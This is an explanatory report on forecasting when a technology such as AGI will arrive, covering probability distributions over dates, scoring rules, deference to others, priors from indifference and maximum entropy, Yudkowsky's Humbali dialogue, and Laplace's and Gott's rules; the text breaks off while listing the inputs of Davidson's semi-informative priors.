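# Forecasting under deep ignorance: how widely to spread probability, and when to defer to better-informed sources

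## What a forecast of an unknown date says, and how it is judged

Technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate when a machine, method or capability that does not yet exist will first appear. Governments and companies want such estimates because training people, passing laws and building factories take years. Sometimes a forecaster can extend a long series of measurements, but sometimes there is almost nothing to go on, with no past cases similar enough to count from and no theory that yields a date. Forecasters in the second position are commonly advised to spread their probability over a wide range of dates and to move towards the opinion of those who know more.

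Much of the recent argument about this advice concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work.

### Reading a distribution over dates

A forecaster who names a single year for a technology's arrival leaves out most of what she believes. She can express more of it with a probability distribution over dates, which writers on AI call a timeline. She can draw this as a density curve, where the area under the curve between two dates is the chance that the technology arrives between them, or as a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that it has arrived by each date. The cumulative curve never falls, and it levels off below 100% if she thinks the technology may never arrive.

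The mode is the most likely date, where the probability density peaks. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance reaches 10% to the date by which it reaches 90%, so there is a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it. The interval's length is the usual measure of a forecast's spread.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will match the best human experts. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The mode of his distribution is 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% on the current term, 35%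 on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. The cumulative probability is therefore 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

Distributions over arrival dates usually have an early peak and a long tail to the right, because the date cannot lie in the past and the delay has no upper limit. Errors about waiting times also tend to multiply. A forecaster who underestimates the remaining work by a factor of two and overestimates the pace by a factor of one and a half underestimates the wait by a factor of three. If her median is ten years from now and her 80% interval allows for a factor of three either way, the interval runs from 3.3 to 30 years, which is less than seven years below the median but twenty above it. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the mode is 4.8 years, and the chance of arrival by then is only about 20%. Even a constant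 chance of arrival per year (a constant hazard rate) produces this skew, because the next year is then always the most likely single year.

Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't, because the median of a right-skewed distribution is later than its mode. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group complained in January 2026 that newspapers had compared its old mode with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had really moved later, though, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030. Since then the group's forecasts have moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

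### What has to arrive

A forecast date is of little use unless the forecaster says what must exist by then. The October 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could judge a year later whether that forecast was right, and contrasts it with the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters at the Forecasting Research Institute. The table compares both with the two forecasts in Ord's essay.

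| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world if its aims were wrong, and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| LEAP, June 2026 | AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
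| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | Not defined | 2027 |

Differences in definition explain some of this range, but hardly all of it. The LEAP panel's standard required success on fewer tasks than Kokotajlo's and was harder only in its cost ceiling, yet the panel's median was twenty years later. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* with a looser standard, which argues that existing systems already count as AGI. He disagrees but thinks the matter is debatable.

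Superforecasters are people chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on subjects other than AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes them as the people with the best record on geopolitical events, and finds that they underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

### Known odds and deep ignorance

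The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty". Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, from calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer does when pricing fire cover. Under uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. He treated roulette and life expectancy as tractable, but wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. The last of these is close to the subject of this report.

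A forecaster is in deep ignorance when they have neither relevant frequencies nor a trusted model from which to derive probabilities. People in this position still state probabilities. Knight observed that a person facing a single case expresses an opinion as odds and treats it like any other probability, and Keynes observed that the need to act pushes people to behave as if they had done the calculation. The resulting probability is a statement of belief, without a record of past cases to support it.

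The amount of data also affects how much a forecast depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities a forecaster holds before she considers a given piece of evidence. Two people with different priors will usually end up close together if data is plentiful, but they will stay roughly where they began if it is scarce.

### Calibration, sharpness and the log score

Knight noticed that this problem can be partly solved by grouping one person's judgements, because their errors show some regularity even when the event being judged belongs to no group of similar events. Calibration builds on the same idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if her 80% intervals contain the truth about 80% of the time.

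Calibration alone is a weak test, however. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) pairs it with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast is, and recommends the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer draws a "state of the weather", then draws an outcome from a bell curve centred on that state, with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the state and issues exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and issues the long-run distribution every time, with variance 2. Both pass the standard check for calibration, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are about 30% narrower. A wide forecast can therefore be calibrated even when it ignores available information that would have narrowed it.

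To compare whole forecasts, statisticians use scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The log score is strictly proper. It equals the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that she gave to what happened, and higher is better. (Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front and treat it as a penalty, which changes nothing of substance.)

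The logarithmic scoring rule heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that then happens. With natural logarithms, an event given 50% scores −0.7 and an event given 4% scores −3.2. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from an outside estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had put less than 4% on a speed-up at least that large by November.

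Suppose two forecasters are predicting when a technology will arrive, and it is certain to arrive within a century. Forecaster A puts 90% probability on one ten-year window and 10% on the other 90 years, spread evenly within each period. Forecaster B spreads probability evenly over all 100 years.

| | Density per year, inside / outside the window | Log score if arrival is inside | Log score if arrival is outside |
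|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 / 0.0011 | −2.41 | −6.80 |
| B | 0.01 / 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 |

Inside the window A's density is nine times B's; outside it is one ninth. A therefore gains ln 9, about 2.20, in the first case and loses the same amount in the second. If the true chance that the technology arrives in the window is q, A's expected lead over B is

q ln 9 − (1 − q) ln 9 = (2q − 1) ln 9,

which is positive whenever q exceeds 50%.

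Suppose q is 60%. A's forecast of 90% is badly overconfident, but she still outscores B by 0.44 on average. B's forecast seems cautious, but it gives the window only a 10% chance, which is further from 60% than A's 90% is. A would have scored another 0.31 higher on average by honestly reporting 60%. If q is instead 10%, B is exactly right and outscores A by 1.76 on average.

The 50% threshold depends on how much probability A put on the window. If she had put 99% on it, the true chance would have to be above about 66% for her to beat B. If she had put 50% on it, a true chance above about 27% would be enough. If she had put 100% on it, a single miss would give her an infinite penalty. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the true probability of the likelier outcome by the same amount, the less confident one gets a better log score on average.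 For example, if the true chance were 70%, a forecast of 50% would score slightly better than A's 90%.

The threshold depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), and it favours whichever forecast of the window is nearer the true chance. The true chance then has to exceed only 54.5% for the 99% forecaster to beat B. The log score also gives no credit for near misses, so A fares no better if the technology arrives one year after her window than if it arrives fifty years after. The continuous ranked probability score, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) classes as a "global" rule, takes account of the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

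All of this assumes a true chance, which nobody can observe for a one-off event. AGI will arrive only once, so each forecaster will get one score, and A could win by luck. Until then, we can judge her window only by her reasons for placing it there and her record on other questions.

### Impressions and beliefs

A forecast may also reflect other people's opinions. An independent impression is usually defined as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe (EA Forum, *Independent impression*), while an all-things-considered belief allows for that deference. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) specifies that an independent impression may take account of other people's reasons, as far as one knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold the view.

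Keeping impressions separate from all-things-considered beliefs prevents double-counting. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) gives the example of Adam, who thinks a claim 80% likely, and Beatrice, an equally good judge, who thinks it 40% likely. Beatrice averages the two and announces 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. Averaging the three impressions, 80%, 40% and 40%, would have given 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis recommends publishing the impression and acting on the all-things-considered belief.

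In practice, it can be hard to separate a forecaster's own view from deference to others. One commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* had this difficulty, having formed a view of AGI by talking to many people. After deferring, this commenter's distribution was somewhat wider and its median later, but the probability of a very early date also rose. Forecasters also use terms inconsistently. Members of the AI Futures Project use "all-things-considered" to mean their model's output plus their own adjustments, which need not involve deferring to anyone.

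Ord argues that because experts persistently disagree, everyone should hold a broad distribution. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept his median at 2038 but still would not rule out arrival within nine months. Lewis argues for strong deference on nearly every question. He thinks the opinions of one's equals and betters should dominate one's own view, which should count for no more than any other equal's.

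The claim that ignorance calls for a wide spread is easy to conflate with the claim that it calls for moving towards better-informed sources. Ord's argument partly does this, since it derives the width from what experts think. But the two claims can conflict. Lewis thinks a forecaster should have little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree, but adopt their answer when they agree. If they agreed on a narrow range of dates, a forecaster following his rule would make a narrow forecast, however little she knew herself.

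## Whether ignorance by itself fixes a distribution

The advice that an ignorant forecaster should spread her probability widely assumes that some distribution represents ignorance, so that she can start from it and narrow it as evidence comes in. The oldest rule for finding that distribution is the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability if you have no reason to think any of them more likely than the others.

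About two centuries ago, Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. He extended the idea to unknown quantities. In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) quotes Laplace's rule that when we do not know the probability of a simple event, we may treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

The principle of indifference works well for a shuffled pack of cards. If someone secretly relabelled the cards, we would face the same problem as before, so we should give every card the same probability. Keynes, who gave the principle its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), showed that it fails in other cases. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, the principle seems to give "red" and "not red" a probability of half each. But it does the same for "black" and "not black", and for "blue" and "not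 blue", which puts a total of 150% on three colours that exclude each other. Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to alternatives that we cannot split into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" fails this test because it includes black, blue and other colours. Any stretch of time also fails, because we can always divide it into shorter ones.

### Chords, cubes and dates

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had already shown in 1888 that, with continuous quantities, the answer can depend on which quantity we spread probability evenly over. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we spread probability evenly over the positions of the chord's endpoints on the circumference, the answer is one third. Spreading it evenly over the chord's distance from the centre gives one half,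 and spreading it evenly over the position of the chord's midpoint within the circle gives one quarter.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler version in 1989, which Reiff (2025), in *The Cube Factory Paradox*, traces back to Bertrand. A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. How likely is the next cube to have an edge of 1 cm or less? As Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, explains, the answer seems to be one half, because 1 cm is half of 2 cm. But the volume can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a volume of 1, so the answer also seems to be one eighth. (An even spread over the area of a face gives one quarter.)

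Real cubes contain a finite number of atoms, so we could count the possible cubes, but giving each the same probability still spreads probability evenly over edge lengths. For example, if the factory builds its cubes out of 1 cm blocks, only two cubes are possible, and giving each a probability of one half gives the two edge lengths equal probability. Counting whole years instead of instants has the same effect for dates.

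Suppose a forecaster knows only that a technology will arrive between 10 and 1,000 years from now, and wants the chance that it arrives within 100 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over years, the answer is 90/990, or 9%. If she spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, the answer is 50%, because 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 are both a factor of ten. She could also assume that a fixed amount of work remains and spread her probability evenly over the average speed of that work. Speed is proportional to one divided by the wait, so the answer is then 91%.

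| What she spreads evenly | Chance before year 100 | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 9% | 505 years | 109 to 901 years |
| Logarithm of the wait | 50% | 100 years | 16 to 631 years |
| Average speed of progress | 91% | 20 years | 11 to 92 years |

Which of these distributions is widest depends on how width is measured. The even spread over years has the longest interval, at 792 years against 615 for the logarithmic one. But the ends of the logarithmic interval differ by a factor of 40, compared with only 8 for the even spread.

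Her choice of limits also affects the probabilities. If she raises the upper limit to 10,000 years, the probability she assigns to dates before year 100 falls from 9% to 0.9% under the even spread over years, and from 50% to 33% under the logarithmic one.

### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

Jaynes believed that ignorance could still determine a distribution, provided we describe precisely what we are ignorant of. For consistency, he required that we assign the same probabilities in two problems if we know exactly the same things about both. He therefore applied indifference to whole problems, whereas Laplace had applied it to events.

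His example is an event that happens at an unknown average rate λ. Two observers watch the same process, but their watches run at different speeds, so that one observer's rate is q times the other's. Let f be the first observer's prior for the rate and g the second's. Because they are describing the same process, the two priors have to agree, which means that f(λ) = q g(qλ). If both observers are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are also in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function:

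f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q.

Only a density proportional to 1/λ satisfies this. It gives every factor of ten the same weight, so it is spread evenly over the logarithm of λ. The same argument applied directly to a waiting time t gives a density proportional to 1/t, which seems to support the middle row of the table.

Jaynes thought that this method also resolved Bertrand's paradox. The problem does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if we move or resize the circle. Only an even spread over the chord's distance from the centre meets this requirement, and it gives a probability of one half. The lecture notes *Ignorance pdfs* apply the same idea to straight lines on a graph. A seemingly neutral even spread over a line's slope strongly favours steep lines. If the slope is spread evenly from 0 to 10, for example, nine lines in ten are steeper than 45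 degrees. The notes instead require a prior that stays the same when we swap the two axes.

This improves on Laplace, but it doesn't give a forecaster a timeline. The density 1/t cannot be normalised, meaning that no constant makes its total probability equal 1. It gives the same weight to every tenfold range of waiting times, such as 1 to 10 years or 10 to 100 years, and there are infinitely many such ranges, both longer and shorter.

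The symmetry also requires more ignorance than anyone has. Jaynes himself says that if changing the scale makes the problem look different to us, we must already have known something about the scale. People who ask when AGI will arrive know a good deal about it. They would be astonished by a wait of three seconds or three billion years, but not by one of thirty years.

For an unknown chance of success θ, Jaynes's symmetry argument gives a prior proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)] instead of Laplace's even spread. He reinterpreted the even spread as the beliefs of someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and so knows that both can happen. His own prior is a problem for forecasting the first arrival of a technology, because all the trials so far have failed. Updating this prior on those failures gives a distribution that still cannot be normalised and has nearly all its weight at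 θ = 0. A later chapter by Jaynes, *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), describes the translation of prior information into probabilities as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

### Maximum entropy and the base measure

Jaynes's other method was for forecasters who know something, but not enough to determine a distribution. They should choose, out of all the distributions that fit what they know, the one with the most entropy. For a list of separate possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

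H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

It is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and highest when all of them have the same amount.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's AGI forecast into three US presidential terms and everything later, with probabilities of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24%. The entropy of this forecast is 1.33. The maximum for four periods is ln 4, or 1.39, which is reached by giving each period 25%, so the maximum-entropy forecast gives a 75% chance of AGI by January 2037. But the last period is far longer than the others. If we replace it with ten more four-year terms, the maximum-entropy forecast spreads probability evenly over thirteen periods and gives only a 3 in 13 chance, or 23%, by the same date.

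Jaynes had a good argument for maximizing entropy once we have chosen how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose we repeat an experiment many times and list every possible sequence of results that fits what we know. The frequencies with the highest entropy occur in the most sequences. Jaynes did not require that anyone be able to run the experiment, so he would have accepted applying the method to a one-off event.

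For a continuous quantity such as a date, Jaynes defined entropy relative to a base measure m, which specifies which sets of dates count as equally large before the forecaster assigns any probability:

H = −∫ p(t) ln [p(t)/m(t)] dt.

A constant m gives every year equal weight, while m(t) = 1/t gives every factor of ten equal weight. Without m, a distribution's entropy would change when we switched from years to their logarithms, even though the forecast stayed the same.

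Now suppose the forecaster knows nothing except the earliest and latest possible dates. Let M be the total size of m between them. The entropy then equals ln M minus a quantity that is zero when p = m/M and positive for every other distribution. The maximum is therefore

p(t) = m(t)/M,

which is the base measure itself, rescaled to add up to 1. Jaynes acknowledged that this brings back the original problem. To know what maximum entropy recommends under complete ignorance, we first have to know which distribution represents complete ignorance.

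If there is no latest possible date, no distribution maximizes entropy relative to a constant base measure. An even spread over the next N years has entropy ln N, so a larger N always gives higher entropy. As N grows, the chance of arrival in the next century, 100/N, shrinks towards zero.

Adding a constraint can solve this. If m is constant and the forecaster knows that the average wait is μ years, maximum entropy gives the exponential distribution:

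p(t) = (1/μ) e^(−t/μ).

This is the distribution for a constant hazard rate of 1/μ per year. With an average wait of 30 years, the median is 21 years and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 69 years. These figures depend on the base measure as well as on the average. With m(t) = 1/t, the same constraint gives a density that we cannot normalise, because too much weight piles up near the present. If we instead fix the average and variance of the logarithm of the wait, that logarithm has a normal distribution.

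It's also hard to see how someone in deep ignorance could know the average wait. Jaynes restricted his method to what he called testable information, which is precise enough that we can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. His example of untestable information is hearing that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100. Much of the evidence about AGI dates, such as the mood of researchers or the look of a demonstration, is more like that example than like a known average.

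### The argument with Humbali

People who have never heard of base measures often make a looser argument from entropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, attacks one version of it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Most of the piece is an imaginary dialogue criticising a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that put the median date for AGI around 2050. An invented character, Chris Humbali, presents himself as the defender of calibration and intellectual humility. Yudkowsky says he wrote Humbali's part after meeting someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he had not moved his forecast towards Open Philanthropy's. He adds that Open Philanthropy itself does not argue like Humbali.

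Humbali asks Yudkowsky what happens if he is wrong. Yudkowsky declines to name a median, but admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050. Humbali replies that such a forecast puts more probability into each year than Open Philanthropy's does, and therefore has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, which means a later median. Yudkowsky asks readers to work out whether this is right before he gives his answer.

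Yudkowsky answers that the argument proves too much. He imagines someone whose median for AGI's arrival is 50,000 years from now. This person might reason that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. Humbali agrees that this distribution has more entropy than his own, and at first calls it too unconfident. Yudkowsky then points out that it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. (With a constant hazard rate, the figure is 98.6%.) Humbali has to admit that he would consider anyone who said this overconfident.

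Humbali now changes his position and says that a distribution over the next century with a median 30 years away is about as uncertain as anyone could be. A wider distribution would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and a narrower one that it probably will, and both claims seem overconfident to him. He concludes that everyone should fall back on his distribution to the extent that they doubt their own. When Yudkowsky asks what to do if he considers that distribution a guess based on bad reasoning, Humbali replies that holding this view would be overconfident too.

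Finally, Humbali says that Yudkowsky should at least move towards what other people think. Yudkowsky asks whether that means everyone on Earth, but Humbali means only himself and the people he spends time with, whom he calls "credible". He also refuses to count the uncertainty already in Yudkowsky's forecast as humility, because Yudkowsky has not moved the whole distribution towards that group's.

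Yudkowsky does make one correction for his own errors, moving his dates somewhat later because events have usually taken longer than he expected. He bases the direction of that correction on a pattern in his past mistakes, whereas the direction of Humbali's depends only on what Humbali's friends happen to believe.

### How readers answered, and what they said for Humbali

One reader traced both of Humbali's positions to a confusion between a base measure and a prior. Humbali first appeals to entropy, treating an even measure over years as if it were a neutral set of beliefs. The usual justification for an even measure is that shifting everything by a fixed amount leaves the problem unchanged, as on a roulette wheel. Dates lack that kind of symmetry, because reversing the order of the next thousand years would create a very different forecasting problem. Later, embarrassed by the 50,000-year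 example, Humbali makes the opposite mistake and treats his own prior as the scale on which everyone should measure confidence.

The same reader thought this later position could at least be made consistent. A community could choose its median opinion as the base measure and place some burden on members who depart from it, such as expecting them to bet. But it would then be measuring distance from the community's opinion, which is not overconfidence.

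Other readers objected that a probability distribution already includes the forecaster's uncertainty, so merely being reminded that she might be wrong should not change it. If she learns that one step of her reasoning was mistaken, she should return to what she believed before taking that step. One reader, commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, pointed out that this can make her more confident. Someone who thinks they saw an object fall upwards becomes much less sure about gravity, then becomes nearly certain again after discovering it was a trick. The commenter thought that the most common mistake in forecasting is to leave out possibilities altogether. Correcting this mistake usually widens a forecast, but it does so by adding particular kinds of surprise, some of which may bring the forecast date closer.

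More entropy may not even bring a forecaster closer to respectable opinion. If she flattens her distribution by moving some probability to the twenty-fourth century, which Humbali's friends consider very unlikely, its entropy rises, but she disagrees with them more.

Several readers defended Humbali, complaining that Yudkowsky had deliberately made him stupid and that the argument relied heavily on this. One noted that humility applies in both directions, since a forecaster with an early median is highly confident that AGI will not come late.

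The best argument for a later median is that doubt makes probability spread out, as heat does, but not into the past. Suppose a forecaster is almost sure that a technology will arrive in four years. As she loses confidence, her probability spreads equally towards earlier and later dates, and at first the median stays the same. But the arrival date can't be in the past, so any probability that would spread past the present is reflected back into the future. If she blurs her forecast this way using a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, the median moves only to 4.2 years. With a standard deviation of twenty years, it moves to about 14 years, and it keeps moving later as the standard deviation grows.

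The picture is mathematically sound and explains why Humbali's conclusion feels natural, but it assumes that doubt spreads evenly over years. If doubt spreads evenly over the logarithm of the wait, there is no barrier, because the present is infinitely far away on that scale. Her median then stays at four years however doubtful she becomes, because half of the probability spreads towards later centuries and half towards the present. Even with a uniform measure over years, she can increase the entropy indefinitely without moving her median by stretching only the later half of her distribution.

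### When more entropy means a later date

Humbali's argument does hold if every forecast is an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with mean μ has entropy 1 + ln μ relative to a constant base measure and a median of 0.69μ, so the two always rise together. Moving a forecast's median from 10 years to 30 raises its entropy by ln 3, about 1.10. For anyone who pictures timelines as curves that start at the present and decline at different speeds, less confidence therefore means a later median.

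Higher entropy no longer implies a later median once the curves can have different shapes. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 35 and 45 years from now, and another spreads his evenly from now to 60 years ahead. His entropy is much higher (4.09 against 2.30), but his median is 30 years and hers is 40. If she took Humbali's advice and moved her distribution towards his, she would expect the technology sooner.

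Jaynes's own framework supports part of the argument. He compares two people, one of whom knows an extra fact, and proves that the better-informed person's maximum-entropy distribution never has more entropy than the other's. So a forecaster who discards a fact she no longer trusts will raise her entropy or leave it unchanged, but her median can move in either direction. Suppose the technology is sure to arrive within a century and the base measure is constant. A forecaster who believes the average wait is 30 years has a median of 23 years, and one who believes it is 70 years has a median of 77. If both stop trusting their averages, they each end up with an even spread and a median of 50 years, which is later than before for the first forecaster and earlier for the second.

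The problem is clearest for a question with only two answers, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2050. Entropy is highest at 50%, where it is 0.69. A forecaster who says 80% has an entropy of 0.50 and must lower her probability to raise it, while one who says 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and must raise his. Humbali's claim that a median 30 years away is the most uncertain view possible amounts to applying this reasoning to a yes-or-no question with a deadline 30 years ahead. With a deadline of 2040, the same reasoning would put everyone's median in 2040. No one can follow it for every deadline at once, because a forecaster who gives 50% to arrival before 2040 and 50% to arrival before 2060 has given no probability to the twenty years in between. Keynes's example of the colour of the book shows the same problem.

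The distribution Humbali regarded as neutral also turned out to be a forecast that people could dispute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", although the LEAP panel's median in June 2026 was still 2050.

A forecaster who allows for errors in her reasoning therefore has to say what she would believe if that reasoning failed. Suppose her model gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2050, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that the model is worthless. If she would say 30% without the model, her overall probability is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30%, or 67.5%. If she would say 90% without it, her overall probability is 82.5%. The same doubt moves her median later in the first case and earlier in the second.

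A reader with some sympathy for Humbali suggested that the forecaster choose that fallback by settling on a definite prior using only the simplest arguments about the world, and then be suspicious of any long argument that takes her far from it. This would give the demand for humility a clear meaning, but the prior would rest on what she knows about the technology, and others could dispute it on those grounds.

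## Estimating a waiting time from the failures so far

Even a forecaster who knows little about a technology usually knows how long people have been trying to build it. Laplace and, much later, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott each proposed a rule that converts this number into a probability distribution over arrival dates.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises are hardly enough to make us certain of a fourth, even though the share of successes so far is 100%. He therefore assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and, as he usually did, treated all values of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

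To apply this to a technology, treat each year of effort as a trial and let p be the unknown chance that a given year succeeds. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the density over p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next year succeeds is the average of p under that density:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If s of the n trials had succeeded, the answer would be (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession. It works as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure before she started counting.

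The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 1/2 in the first year to 1/12 after ten failures and 1/66 after 64. The true chance p never changes, but each failure is evidence that p is small. If we multiply together the chances of failure in each of the next m years, most of the terms cancel, leaving

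P(m more failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

This is one half when m = n + 1, so after 70 years of failure the median wait is another 71 years.

### Gott's rule and the start of the clock

Gott's reasoning doesn't mention trials. Suppose a wait has lasted T years, and the forecaster has no reason to think she is observing it near its beginning or near its end. The fraction of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If at least t more years remain, that fraction is at most T/(T + t), so

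P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t).

This is almost the same as Laplace's formula. The median remaining wait is T, and the 80% interval runs from T/9 to 9T. The tail is so long that the average wait is infinite.

People usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. With that start date, T is 70 years, the median date for AGI is 2096, and the 80% interval runs from 2034 to 2656. The chance of AGI within the next thousand years is 93%. If T is instead 50,000 years, as in Yudkowsky's reply to Humbali, that chance is 2%.

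In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests counting from the time when the event becomes much more likely than before. The Gherkin, a London tower, could not collapse before builders finished it in 2003, and a nuclear war could not happen before two countries had nuclear weapons. By this standard, 1956 is a reasonable start date for AGI, but the Stone Age is not.

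Gott's assumption about the observer is also questionable, because people don't ask about AGI at random moments. Suppose the number of people asking doubles every five years until AGI arrives. Then half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last five years. A forecaster who considers herself a random member of everyone who ever asks would estimate a median wait of five years, however long ago work on AGI began.

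### Years, months or decades

The forecast from Laplace's rule also depends on how long a trial lasts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because their methods assign different probabilities to a quiet decade before any data are considered, 1/2 for Ada's and 1/11 for Byron's.

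Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to divide time into ever shorter trials. In the limit, the chance of no event in the next t years becomes T/(T + t), which is Gott's rule. They also tried starting from Jaynes's prior for an unknown rate, which is proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, this gives

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

The formula fails when S is zero, because it then implies that the event will never happen. Adding one imaginary success fixes this by changing the exponent to −(S + 1), which again gives Gott's rule when S is zero.

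The result no longer depends on the unit of time, but it still depends on the choice of base measure. Adding the imaginary success is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over the rate λ, which makes very low rates unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this, and warn that their rule gives poor guidance when we have good reasons to expect a long wait and have observed for only a short time.

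The choice of prior matters less when there are more past events to learn from. With Chile's last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, Jaynes's prior gives a 62% chance of another before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With the last fourteen, going back to 1906, Jaynes's prior gives 55.6% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%. A technology that has never existed has no past arrivals to reduce the effect of the prior in this way.

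Forecasters can also go wrong by keeping the daily chance of an event fixed over a long period. The RAND Forecasting Initiative publishes a formula that treats each day as a trial and applies today's estimated chance to every remaining day. This makes little difference over a few months. But after 70 years without an event, the formula gives a 63% chance of one in the next 70, compared with 50% under Gott's rule, because it doesn't lower the daily chance as more years pass without an event.

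### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most serious problem with Laplace's rule is its starting point. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, even though they already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a related objection to spreading probability evenly over p, which treats a value between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many real processes rarely succeed, so very low values deserve more weight.

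In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to fix this while still using very little evidence. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

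His method has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first attempt.
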